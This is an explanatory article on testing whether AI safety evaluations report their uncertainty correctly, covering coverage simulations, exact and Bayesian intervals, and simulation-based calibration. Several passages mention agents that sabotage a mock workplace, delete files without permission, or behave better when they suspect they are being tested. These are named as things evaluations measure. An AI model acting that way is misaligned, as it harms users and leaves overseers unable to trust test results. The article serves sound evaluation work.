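# Testing whether AI safety evaluations report their own uncertainty correctly

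## What an error bar promises, and how a known answer can test it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. Evaluators may ask a chatbot for instructions it should refuse to give, or put an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or command line) into a mock workplace and watch for sabotage. The result is usually a number. For example, the chatbot might give harmful replies to 3% of the prompts, or the agent might finish 40% of the hacking tasks. Developers rely on these numbers when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

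A test takes only a sample of what a system might do, so careful evaluators report a range, called an error bar, around the result, such as 3% with a 95% interval from 1% to 5%. Error bars come from statistical procedures, some of which produce bad ones. An error bar that is too narrow doesn't look wrong, so a reader who sees the whole range below a safety threshold stops worrying.

A tester can check the procedure that produces error bars by making up data with a known right answer, running the procedure on them, and seeing whether the error bar contains that answer, then repeating this a few thousand times. A single error bar from a real evaluation can't be checked this way, because the right answer is what the evaluators were trying to find out. Medical statisticians routinely run such tests. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017)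 reviewed one year's volume of a leading journal and found at least one simulation study in 199 of its 264 research articles.

### From a set of tasks to an interval

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coding agent deletes files it has no permission to touch. The developer collects a set of tasks and runs the agent on each, perhaps several times, because its behaviour varies from run to run. A scorer then marks each run as a failure or not. The scorer may be a person, a script, or an AI judge, which is another language model that reads the record of the run. Finally, an analyst turns the marks into a failure rate and an interval. These steps make up the evaluation pipeline, and a mistake in any of them ends up in the reported result.

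The estimand is the quantity that the pipeline should measure. Evaluators often leave it vague, although the correct error bar depends on it. "How often the agent deletes files" could mean how often on these particular tasks, or how often on tasks of this kind in general. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the system always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half. With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, the score on the fixed set is always 50%, so it has no sampling error. An analyst who pools the 1,000 runs and applies the textbook formula gets a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. But for new tasks of the same kind the right margin is about 10 points, because ten identical runs of one task carry no more information than one run. (Statisticians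 call such data clustered.) The pooled interval is therefore too wide for the fixed tasks and much too narrow for tasks of this kind in general. Ye cites work by Zhou and colleagues that found a milder version in real data from code-writing tests, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If the whole test were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true value. Strictly, it doesn't give the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. A credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics, does, but it requires a prior, a set of probabilities that the analyst assigns to the possible values before seeing the data and then updates. With a prior that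 treats all failure rates as equally likely, zero failures in 100 runs yield a 95% credible interval from 0.03% to 3.6%. Given that prior, the analyst can say there is a 95% probability that the true failure rate is in that range.

People mix up the two all the time, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out. They nevertheless hold both to one standard, which is coverage. Nominal coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval should contain the true value. Actual coverage is the share in which it does. Where actual coverage falls below nominal coverage there is undercoverage, and the error bars are too narrow or sit in the wrong place. (Bayesian analyses also have checks of their own, aimed at the prior and the software.)

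A standard interval accounts for sampling error, the chance variation in which runs go wrong. It usually leaves out every other source of error, including the choice of tasks, as in Ye's example, and scoring. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the scorer catches 80% of the bad runs but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The evaluation will report a rate of about 2.8%. With 10,000 runs, the textbook interval will be narrow, from roughly 2.5% to 3.1%, but well above the true rate of 1%.

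The agent may also behave differently with real users from how it behaves in the test. More testing does not fix this, and can make the interval less likely to contain the true rate in deployment. Hou and Wang (2026) give an example in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*. It concerns survey answers that language models write in place of people, but the same arithmetic applies here. The true rate in the population of interest is 45%, and the source of the data has a rate of 50%. A good type of 95% interval contains the 45% in 81.4% of repetitions with 100 observations, but in only 10.9% with 1,000, because the extra data narrow the interval around 50%.

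### An agent that misbehaves once in a hundred runs

In an ideal case, the scorer is perfect, the runs are independent, and the test is just like real use. The agent has exactly a 1% chance of misbehaving in each run, and evaluators who don't know this rate test it 100 times.

The interval in most introductory textbooks takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

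Here n is the number of runs. The formula approximates the spread of results with a normal distribution, the bell curve, which works reasonably well for common events and many runs but fails for rare events. If the agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that all 100 runs go well is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%. When that happens, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 100 clean runs had proved that the agent never misbehaves.

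The table goes through the possible results, with the exact interval, a rival method, alongside.

| Failures in 100 runs | Chance of this result | Textbook interval | Contains 1%? | Exact interval | Contains 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0% to 0% | no | 0% to 3.6% | yes |
| 1 | 37.0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | yes | 0.03% to 5.4% | yes |
| 2 | 18.5% | −0.7% to 4.7% | yes | 0.2% to 7.0% | yes |
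| 3 | 6.1% | −0.3% to 6.3% | yes | 0.6% to 8.5% | yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.2% to 7.8% | yes | 1.1% to 9.9% | no |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.7% to 9.3% | yes | 1.6% to 11.3% | no |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | starts at 1.3% or higher | no | starts at 2.2% or higher | no |

The chances in the rows where the textbook interval contains 1% add up to an actual coverage of about 63%, compared with the nominal 95%. Nearly all the misses come from the first row, where the evaluators see no failures and the error bar has zero width. This is the worst kind of error for a safety test because it makes the system look safer than it is.

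Rarer failures make coverage worse. If the agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will contain no failures about 90% of the time, and coverage drops below 10%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) note in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that for any fixed number of runs, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero. Adding runs can also lower coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, they found, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592. This happens because the upper end of the interval for exactly one failure is just above 0.5% at 591 runs and just below it at 592, so the interval from a fairly common result stops containing the true rate.

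The exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, does not rely on the bell curve. It includes every failure rate except those that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. With no failures in n runs, the upper end is the failure rate that would give exactly a 2.5% chance of no failures, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 100 runs, this is 3.6%.

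The Clopper-Pearson interval's actual coverage never falls below the nominal level, whatever the true rate. In the 100-run example its coverage is about 98%, and whenever it misses the true rate, it makes the agent look worse than it is. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and prefer others for ordinary use. For a test of rare and serious failures, though, some excess caution seems acceptable.

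The rule of three is a cruder tool that needs no software. If n runs show no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which n runs would have a 5% chance of showing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious adverse event with an operation and might conclude that none would occur.

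For 100 runs with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%, while the exact interval gives 3.6%. Both are right, because the exact interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, give the two-ended version of the rule as 3.69/n.

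By the same rule, evaluators need about 300 runs without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to claim a rate below one in 10,000.

The 3/n bound covers only failures that the scorer would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells people who pool medical studies to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harms when a study reports none. If a scorer catches only half of the failures, 100 clean runs put the bound on the true rate at about 6%. The bound is also an upper limit and a poor estimate of the failure rate. An agent with 100 clean runs gets a limit of 3%, and one with 1,000 clean runs gets 0.3%. An analyst who uses those figures in a risk calculation will conclude that the first agent is ten times as dangerous, although neither has ever failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this complaint from the Bayesian side, arguing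 that a cautious choice at one step of an analysis can backfire at the next.

### The coverage test as a recipe

The 100-run example is simple enough to work out exactly. Most real pipelines are not. They average over tasks of different sizes, throw out broken runs, fit a curve, or build the interval by resampling the data, and no table of seven rows will cover that. Simulation will:

1. Choose a true value, such as a failure rate of 1%.
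2. Let a computer generate a data set from a process with that true value, in the same form as the real data: so many tasks, so many runs of each.
3. Run the analysis on it, exactly as on real data.
4. Record a hit if the interval contains the true value and a miss if it does not.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The share of hits is the estimate of actual coverage.

The true value in step 1 is a synthetic ground truth, meaning that the tester knows this value because they built the data, or sometimes the AI system under test, to have that value.

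Step 3 is where testers can most easily cheat by accident. One pitfall Morris and colleagues list is confusing the information used to run the simulation with the information an analyst could have. If the analysis code receives the true spread between tasks, which no real analyst has, the test will make the analysis look better than it is. Testers also need to account for analyses that crash. When a model fails to fit, a real analyst will try a simpler one, so the test should include that fallback. Dropping the crashed repetitions would mean testing the procedure only on easy data.

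Morris and colleagues propose planning such a study with ADEMP, which stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. In the 100-run example, the aim is to find out whether the textbook interval suits rare failures. The data-generating mechanism is 100 independent runs, each with a 1% chance of failure, though a fuller study would vary both the number of runs and the chance of failure. The estimand is the 1% chance of failure. The methods are the textbook interval and a strong alternative, the exact interval. Coverage is the main performance measure but should not be the only one.

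They show why by simulating clinical trials and analysing them with a model that made a wrong assumption about how patients' risk changes over time. The estimated benefit of the treatment was off by about 10%. Coverage was still 96.0%, which looks perfect, because the model also overstated its standard error by 11.5%, and the wider intervals made up for the bias. These errors may not offset each other in another data set, so testers also check the estimate's average error and compare its actual spread with the stated standard error.

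A simulation has an error bar too. If B repetitions give an estimated coverage C, the standard error of C, or Monte Carlo error, is

√( C(1 − C) / B )

With 95% coverage and 2,000 repetitions, the standard error of the estimated coverage is 0.49 percentage points. An estimate of 93% would then be a sign of real undercoverage, but 94.6% could easily be chance. With 100 repetitions the standard error is 2.2 points, and the tester could hardly tell 95% from 91%. The error is largest when coverage is 50%, where reducing it to half a point takes 10,000 repetitions. B is the number of these repetitions, not the number of runs in the evaluation, and increasing it makes the coverage estimate more precise without changing the procedure being tested.

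All this takes only computer time, yet even statisticians testing other people's error bars mostly leave out their own. Morris and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen simulation studies from that journal volume, and 93 did not mention Monte Carlo error. Of the 87 whose number of repetitions they analysed, only four gave a reason for the number.

### Planted effects, including an effect of zero

Many evaluations measure a difference, such as whether a new version of a model misbehaves more often than the old one, or whether a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. To check such an evaluation, the tester plants an effect of known size in the data or in a system and sees whether the pipeline recovers it.

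The most useful true difference to test is often zero. If the pipeline is run repeatedly on two versions of an agent with the same failure rate, it should report a difference about 5% of the time at a 5% significance threshold. But if each version has its own 20 scenarios with ten runs in each, a moderate correlation of 0.3 between runs within a scenario multiplies the variance of each failure rate by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. An analysis that treats each version's 200 runs as independent will then report a "significant" difference about 31% of the time, an error that a single real evaluation would not reveal.

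A pipeline that never reports an effect would pass the zero test, so the tester also has to plant real effects and check whether the pipeline detects them. If one version fails in 10% of runs and the other in 15%, a comparison with 200 independent runs of each will detect the difference only about a third of the time. Readers can therefore learn very little from a report of "no significant difference" in a comparison of that size.

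Shuffling the labels, so that chance alone decides which run belongs to which version, creates a true difference of zero. Resampling separately from two real sets of results can leave a true difference between them, even if the original results did not differ significantly. If the observed rates were 4% and 6%, the resampled data have a true difference of two percentage points, and correct detections of it would be counted as false alarms. Morris and colleagues warn against this mistake.

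### A good average can hide a bad case

A coverage figure is always an average. It is meant to average over repetitions, and averaging over different tasks or true values can be badly misleading. Hou and Wang give an example in which intervals have 99% coverage on 90% of tasks and 59% coverage on the other 10%, so the average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. The procedure passes, even though its error bars miss the true value 41% of the time on one task in ten. If those are the tasks on which the system behaves dangerously, the average hides the failure where it matters most. Coverage for a given task or true value is called conditional coverage, and a tester has to report it separately to reveal such failures.

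Statisticians disagree about whether to judge an interval by its average coverage or by its coverage at each true value. Agresti and Coull argue that the average is more relevant than the worst case, because most people who use intervals care about performance across the many problems they will meet. Morris and colleagues advise against averaging over true values, because a method ought to work at each of them. The second view seems right for safety evaluations, judging by the textbook interval. Its coverage at 100 runs, averaged over all true rates from 0% to 100%, is 92.2% in Agresti and Coull's calculation, which is only slightly too low. At a true rate of 1%, however, its coverage is 63%. Safety evaluators often deal with rates that low and rarely with rates near 50%.

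Even a flawless 95% interval covers the true value too rarely when the estimated standard error happens to be small, and too often when it happens to be large. When Morris and colleagues sorted their simulated repetitions by estimated standard error, coverage was 91.5% in the lowest third and 98.0% in the highest. They tell readers not to worry about this, because an analyst with one data set cannot know which third it belongs to. That is reasonable, but it does not apply to the zero-width interval, because an analyst who sees no failures in 100 runs knows they are in that case.

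### Only in worlds like the simulated one

As Morris and colleagues point out, a coverage test shows how a procedure behaves only in the specific scenarios the tester simulated. It is easy to choose scenarios that make the procedure look good. Of the 97 studies in their sample that generated data from a mathematical model, 69 took none of the model's settings from real data.

When an interval is tested in simulation, a failure is more informative than a pass. The textbook interval failed even with independent runs and a perfect scorer, so unrealistically hard conditions can't explain its failure. A pass under such favorable conditions may not carry over to a real evaluation. The exact interval, for example, guarantees at least 95% coverage when runs are independent, but it can fall far short when they aren't. Suppose evaluators run each of ten tasks ten times to estimate the failure rate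 over all tasks of that kind. The agent always fails on one in ten of all such tasks and never fails on the rest, so the true rate is 10%. In 35% of such evaluations, the ten tasks include none that the agent fails, and the exact interval ends at 3.6%. In another 26%, they include two or more, and the interval starts above 10%. The "exact" 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only 39% of evaluations. A simulation with 100 independent runs would never reveal this, however many times the tester repeated it.

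## Tests for Bayesian estimates before and after the data arrive

The exact interval fails on ten clustered tasks because it treats 100 runs as independent. A hierarchical Bayesian model drops that assumption. It estimates each task's failure rate and how much the tasks differ. The more they differ, the wider its interval for new tasks of the same kind. The model can have several layers, with runs grouped by task, tasks by topic and topics by domain.

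The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built a Bayesian framework called HiBayES. The institute's announcement, *HiBayES*, gives cost as one reason for building it. A single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation, so evaluators often have only a few runs to analyse. In the accompanying paper, also titled *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) say that conventional methods need 20 to 30 results per group, while theirs remains reliable with fewer than 20 per evaluation.

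The saving comes from sharing information between groups. Suppose an agent makes five runs in each of ten groups of tasks. It fails in about 20% of the runs in nine groups and never in the tenth. Taken alone, five runs without a failure give an exact interval from 0% to 52%, which is too wide to be much use. But a statistical model can use the other groups as evidence that failure rates cluster around 20%. If it gives that evidence the weight of ten extra runs, it adds two expected failures in ten runs to none in five and estimates a failure rate of 2/15, or 13%. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It makes estimates from small samples more stable, but the estimates then depend on the model's assumption about how similar the groups are. If the tenth group is safer or more dangerous than the rest, pooling understates the difference.

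With plenty of data, Bayesian and conventional intervals differ little. In the first example in the HiBayES paper, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The conventional 95% interval for coding is almost the same, at about 44% to 50%. Luettgau and colleagues remark that the conventional standard errors are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and could mislead, but one standard error either way gives only a 68% interval. The argument for the Bayesian model therefore rests on small samples, where a test against known answers would be most useful.

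### The checks in HiBayES

The paper recommends prior predictive checks, which simulate data from the model before it is fitted. It also mentions posterior predictive checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, but doesn't include them in its examples. The *Checkers* page of the HiBayES software documentation lists built-in versions of both. Each check draws a plot and passes if the user approves it. HiBayES's *Getting Started* explains how to turn off approval when there are many models and inspect the plots later.

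The other built-in checks mostly concern the sampling algorithm. The posterior usually can't be written as a formula, so Bayesian software takes thousands of random draws from it. One check, R-hat, compares several independent chains of draws and fails if they disagree. Another counts numerical breakdowns called divergences. Two more estimate how well the model would predict new data.

Neither the paper nor the list of built-in checks contains a parameter recovery study, simulation-based calibration or a coverage test, although users can add their own checks. The paper's three demonstrations use real benchmark results, for which nobody knows the true success rates. They show that the method runs and gives plausible answers, which is weaker evidence than showing that it recovers known success rates.

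### What a prior predicts

*Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide from the Bayesian analysis software library ArviZ, describes how to run a prior predictive check. Without using the observed data, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from each draw, plots the results, and judges whether they look reasonable given what is known about the subject. If the simulated data look absurd, the analyst changes the model and repeats the check.

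Many absurd priors result from the scale on which analysts write them. Models of failure rates usually work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. The log-odds are 0 at a failure rate of 50%, −4.6 at 1% and +4.6 at 99%. An analyst who wants to assume very little might choose a normal prior on the log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Yet this prior puts about 65% of its weight on failure rates below 1% or above 99%, because 4.6 is only 0.46 standard deviations from the mean.

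| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight below 1% or above 99% | Weight between 10% and 90% | Simulated tests of 100 runs that all pass or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 17% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 86% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 97% | 0.01% |

The difference matters most when there are few runs. After five clean runs, the model with a prior standard deviation of 10 gives a probability of about 77% that the failure rate is below 1%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the probability is 0.7%. Five runs are too few to establish whether the failure rate is that low, so both probabilities depend almost entirely on the prior.

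A standard deviation of 1.5 is sensible for benchmark scores, which usually fall in the middle of the range, but it is a poor choice for rare misbehaviour. A sample configuration in HiBayES's *Statistical Models* is narrower, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall log-odds. Under this prior, the chance of an overall rate below 1% is about two in a million. Users can change both numbers. An evaluator who expects rare failures could centre the prior on −4.6 and keep the standard deviation of 1.5, which puts 95% of the prior probability on rates between 0.05% and 16%.

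The priors on differences between groups need the same check. In the model that Luettgau and colleagues fitted to the coding and reasoning questions, the spread between domains has a prior concentrated below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. They call their priors mildly informative, but they found success rates of 47% and 84%, a gap of 1.78 on that scale. The prior gives a gap that large a probability of less than one in a million. With 8,025 answers, the data outweighed the prior. With 20 answers per domain and the same success rates, the model would shrink the estimated gap from 37 percentage points to roughly two. A plot of gaps simulated from the prior would have shown this problem before any answers were collected.

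### Recovering a known value

A parameter recovery study is a Bayesian test related to the coverage test. The tester compares the model's estimates with the true values used to simulate the data. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) warn against using a single true value, because correct software can then seem to fail and faulty software can seem to pass.

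A correct Bayesian 95% interval need not contain the true value in 95% of simulations if the tester fixes that value. Suppose the true value μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the analyst sees one measurement y, which equals μ plus normal noise of variance 1. The correct posterior has mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71. If the tester always sets μ to 0, the 95% interval contains it in 99.4% of simulations. If the tester always sets μ to 2, coverage drops to 78%, because the prior shifts the estimate towards zero. If a programmer mistakenly enters 10 for both variances, the interval becomes about three times too wide and contains the true value in practically every simulation, whether μ is 0 or 2.

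A Bayesian interval has its nominal coverage on average over the prior, so a fair test of the software must also average over the prior.

### Why the rank is uniform

Simulation-based calibration does so by drawing a new true value from the prior each time. In the form that Talts and colleagues gave it, the test has five steps:

1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y from the model with that true value.
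3. Run the software on y and collect L draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ. This count, from 0 to L, is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is correct, every rank is equally likely. The reason lies in two ways of writing the probability of a true value and a dataset together:

p(θ) × p(y | θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

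The left side describes steps 1 and 2, in which the true value comes first and the data follow. The right side gives the same pairs in the opposite order, with the dataset first and then a value from the correct posterior for that dataset. So once y is fixed, the true value is a draw from the correct posterior. Correct software adds L more independent draws from the same distribution. These L + 1 numbers are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the true value has probability 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank from smallest to largest. This holds for every dataset, and so for all of them together.

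The test doesn't require knowing the correct posterior, so it works for models too complicated to solve by hand. It also checks many intervals at once, because the share of ranks in the middle 95% is the coverage of the 95% interval, and the same holds for the middle 50% and the 50% interval.

When the histogram isn't flat, its shape helps to identify the fault:

| Shape of the histogram | What is wrong with the computed posterior |
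|---|---|
| U-shaped, with too many ranks at both ends | Too narrow, so the true value often falls outside it |
| Humped, with too many ranks in the middle | Too wide |
| Sloping up to the right | Too low, so it understates a failure rate |
| Sloping down to the right | Too high, so it overstates a failure rate |
| Flat, with a spike at each end | Successive draws resemble each other and carry less information than their number suggests |

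Testers can remove the spikes by thinning the draws, for example by keeping only every tenth one. Chance also makes the bars uneven. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per bar, so 50 bars require 1,000 simulated datasets, with the model fitted to each. Each bar's count will still vary by four or five in either direction, so small faults remain hard to see.

A histogram that is clearly not flat shows that the simulator, the model code and the sampling algorithm are not all consistent with each other, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

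### Software that ignores the data

The software can pass this test even if a bug makes it ignore the evaluation data and return draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so all L + 1 numbers are again exchangeable and the histogram is flat.

Several published papers took this to be an unavoidable limit of the method. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) showed that it comes from ranking only the parameters. Testers can rank any quantity computed from the parameters and the data together, and they recommend the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data given a parameter value. With correct software, the true value and the posterior draws have the same likelihood on average. If the software returns draws from the prior instead, their likelihoods tend to be lower than the true value's, so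 the true value repeatedly ranks near the top.

One experiment compared parameter ranks with likelihood ranks on a model with two unknown means and three observations. When the program returned the prior instead of the posterior, the parameter ranks looked fine, but the likelihood ranks went wrong after a handful of simulations. When the program ignored only one of the three observations, the likelihood ranks took about 20 simulations to show the error. With 20 observations and one ignored, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although ranking the likelihood of the missing observation by itself exposed the bug fairly quickly. An indexing error that drops one task from an evaluation would be the same kind of fault, so a tester should rank the likelihood of each task's results separately to catch it.

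Modrák and colleagues also proved that for any error in the posterior, there is some quantity whose ranks will reveal it. They construct this quantity as the ratio of the correct posterior to the computed one, so a tester would already need to know the correct posterior to use it. In practice, they found it hard to think of an accidental bug that would go undetected if a tester checked the ranks of both the parameters and the likelihood.

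### The dataset in hand

An evaluator who already has results needs to know whether the software works for those results, not just on average over the prior. The region that matters may be a small part of the prior, and errors there can disappear in the average or cancel out against opposite errors elsewhere.

In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) run the test on parameter values that are plausible given the real data. They fit the model to the real data and draw "true" values from the posterior. They then simulate new data from each value, refit the model to the real and simulated data together, and rank the true value among the new posterior draws. The first posterior acts as the prior for the second fit, so the exchangeability argument still holds.

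Säilynoja and colleagues first tested a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, much like an evaluation with 50 tasks and five runs of each. The model has two mathematically equivalent forms. The centred form treats each group's value as a parameter, while the non-centred form calculates it as the overall mean plus a standardised offset multiplied by the spread between groups. Both forms passed the ordinary test with 500 simulations. The researchers then ran the posterior version of the test on two datasets. On the dataset where the groups differed a lot and the noise was small, the non-centred form got the tails of the overall mean and of the spread wrong. On the dataset where the groups were nearly alike and the noise was large, the centred form overestimated the spread. Both errors would matter to an evaluator because the spread between tasks sets the width of the error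 bar for new tasks.

The software's routine warnings picked up trouble in these cases too. They did not give its direction or size, which the rank plots did.

The ordinary test can also flag problems that don't matter for the data at hand. On a model of hare and lynx populations, fitted to old fur-trade records, it flagged a problem caused by parameter combinations that the records rule out. The posterior version found no problem with the analysis of the actual records, and each of its simulations ran more than five times as fast.

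### A wrong model can pass

Both versions fit a model to data simulated from that same model. If the model is wrong about how real evaluation data arise, the simulated data are wrong in the same way, and the histogram stays flat. Talts et al. and Modrák et al. both state this limitation.

The agent in the earlier example always fails on one task in ten and never on the others. An analyst who models all 100 runs as independent, with a single failure rate, can pass simulation-based calibration perfectly and still get an interval that is far too narrow for new tasks. A posterior predictive check can expose the mismatch if the analyst looks at failures per task. If the real data contain ten failures in 100 runs, the fitted model will easily reproduce that total. It won't reproduce the pattern across tasks, because the agent failed one task all ten times and never failed the other nine. With independent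 runs at a 10% failure rate, the probability of failing a given task all ten times is one in ten billion.

Real agents behave somewhat like this. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, Luettgau and colleagues found that agents mostly passed either all of their attempts at a task or none. A beta-binomial model, which lets success probabilities vary more freely between tasks, predicted the results better than a plain binomial one. That comparison only ranks the statistical models, so the best one could still describe the data poorly. Säilynoja and colleagues note that posterior predictive checks are also somewhat lenient, because they use the same data to fit the model and to judge it.

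Simulation-based calibration can miss a wrong prior because it draws its true values from that same prior. Suppose an analyst estimates a single failure rate with the prior from the sample configuration, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale. After 100 runs without a failure, the central 95% credible interval is 1.1% to 7.2%, and any failure moves it higher. For an agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs, the interval therefore always excludes the true rate. The estimate still passes the test, since this prior almost never produces a rate as low as 1%. The error makes the agent look worse than it is, but a prior that strongly favoured tiny failure rates would make a dangerous agent look safe and would pass just as easily.

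A safety evaluation therefore also needs an ordinary coverage test at chosen failure rates, including rates that are unlikely under the prior. Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee that the analysis will pass this test, which is why the test is useful when the prior is in doubt.

### Stretching intervals that are too narrow

Some models are so slow to fit that analysts replace the full sampling algorithm with a quick approximation. Variational inference, a common one, picks the closest match to the posterior from a set of simpler distributions, and the result is often too narrow. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, propose using the calibration test to correct the width. For each simulated dataset, they subtract the approximate posterior's mean from the true value and divide by the approximate posterior's standard deviation. If the widths are right,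 these ratios have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 2.5, the intervals are too narrow by that factor, and the analyst widens the interval from the real data by 2.5.

In a toy model whose posterior had deliberately been made three times too narrow, the method gave a widening factor of 3.08. In a second test, on a textbook dataset of effects in eight schools, variational intervals for the average effect needed widening by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6, depending on the interval and the variant of the method. With a single factor of 2.48, the 95% interval had 95.8% coverage and the 50% interval had 50.5%.

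The correct posteriors, however, were only about twice as wide as the variational ones. The extra widening compensated for approximations that were centred too high for some datasets and too low for others. The repaired interval has the right coverage on average but is too wide and off-centre for a given dataset. It also relies on every assumption of the model, so it does not protect against misspecification.

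Cai and colleagues show that the repair can damage a correct analysis when the true values are drawn from the posterior to focus it on the data in hand. In the model with one measurement, an observation of y = 1 gives a correct posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The repair changes these to 0.75 and 0.61. Under the correct posterior, the new "95%" interval has only an 89% chance of containing the true value. The error comes from refitting the simulated data with the original prior. Säilynoja and colleagues avoid it by including the real data in the second fit. Cai and colleagues think the simpler version may still work for hierarchical models with many groups, where the groups provide the repetition.

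### One parameter recovered, two barely

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026), a study of how language models make decisions, illustrates a fuller set of tests. The goal is to measure how closely a system's choices follow expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The statistical model has three sets of unknowns: the system's beliefs about what will happen, the utilities it assigns to outcomes, and its sensitivity, which ranges from random choice at zero to always picking the best option.

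Helzner first ran a prior predictive check on the share of choices that pick the best option. The simulated shares ranged from chance level to nearly 100%, as intended. Helzner then ran a recovery study with 50 simulated datasets. The 90% interval for sensitivity contained the true value in 45 of them, exactly the nominal share, although the Monte Carlo error with so few datasets is about four percentage points. Estimates of beliefs and utilities had wide intervals and correlated errors, because choices depend mainly on the product of the two. If a system considered a prize half as likely but valued it twice as much, its choices would be nearly the same, so the data can hardly separate beliefs from utilities.

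All three passed simulation-based calibration with 999 simulations. An interval can have exactly the right coverage and still be so wide that it is almost uninformative, and only the recovery study showed which estimates were informative enough to use.

Helzner then added choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, which in theory are enough to identify the utilities. With the total number of choices held fixed, this narrowed the intervals for the utilities by 0.8%. Doubling the number of ordinary choices cut the error in sensitivity by 27%. A proof that enough data would identify a parameter therefore doesn't establish how well 50 choices will estimate it.

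Helzner had to repeat the same tests for real systems because the new tasks changed what the prior implied. The original prior predicted mostly near-random choices on the insurance claims and urn gambles given to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Helzner replaced it with priors under which simulated systems pick the best option 76% to 78% of the time, a target chosen by judgement. The new recovery studies had 20 simulated datasets each, enough to catch only large errors. For the insurance task, the analysis of Claude relied on the calibration run done for GPT-4o, although the two systems had produced different inputs to the statistical model.

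The study found that GPT-4o's sensitivity on the insurance task fell as its temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its output, increased. The estimated slope was −24.6, with a 90% interval from −52.4 to −6.7. For Claude, the slope was −2.9, with an interval from −42.9 to 30.8. Helzner also calculated that the Claude experiment could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 or more in either direction, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

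## Simulations of the intervals put around benchmark scores

Few evaluations use a purpose-built Bayesian model, and most report no error bar. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Evaluators who do report an error bar usually choose the textbook interval from the 100-run example or a bootstrap interval. To bootstrap a score, an analyst draws thousands of new data sets from the observed results, with replacement, recalculates the score on each, and takes the middle 95% of those scores. The bootstrap works for almost any metric and needs no formula, but on small evaluations it mostly doesn't deserve its reputation for being robust.

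### Small evaluations with a known accuracy

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the whole experiment five times, which reduced the Monte Carlo error to about a tenth of a percentage point. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated decades earlier. With fewer questions, it contained the true accuracy less often. Bootstrap intervals, computed with 10,000 resamples per data set, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, and did worse on smaller data sets.

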